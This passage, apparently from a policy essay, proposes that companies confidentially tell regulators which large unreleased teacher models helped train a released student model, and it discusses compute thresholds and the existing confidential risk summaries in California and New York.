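A reporting duty would meet most of the objections with little extra work. A company releasing a student would tell the regulator in confidence which large unreleased models had helped train it, how they were used, and what tests the company had run on them. A size threshold for teachers would exclude the image captioners and most of the graders. The rule would apply to any teacher above that size, so it would not need New York's comparison of capabilities. California already receives confidential summaries of internal risk, and New York will too once its amended Act takes effect in January 2027. Companies could add the information to those summaries.

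The threshold would still matter. At 10²⁶ operations, Meta would probably not have had to report Behemoth. At the EU's 10²⁵, it would.
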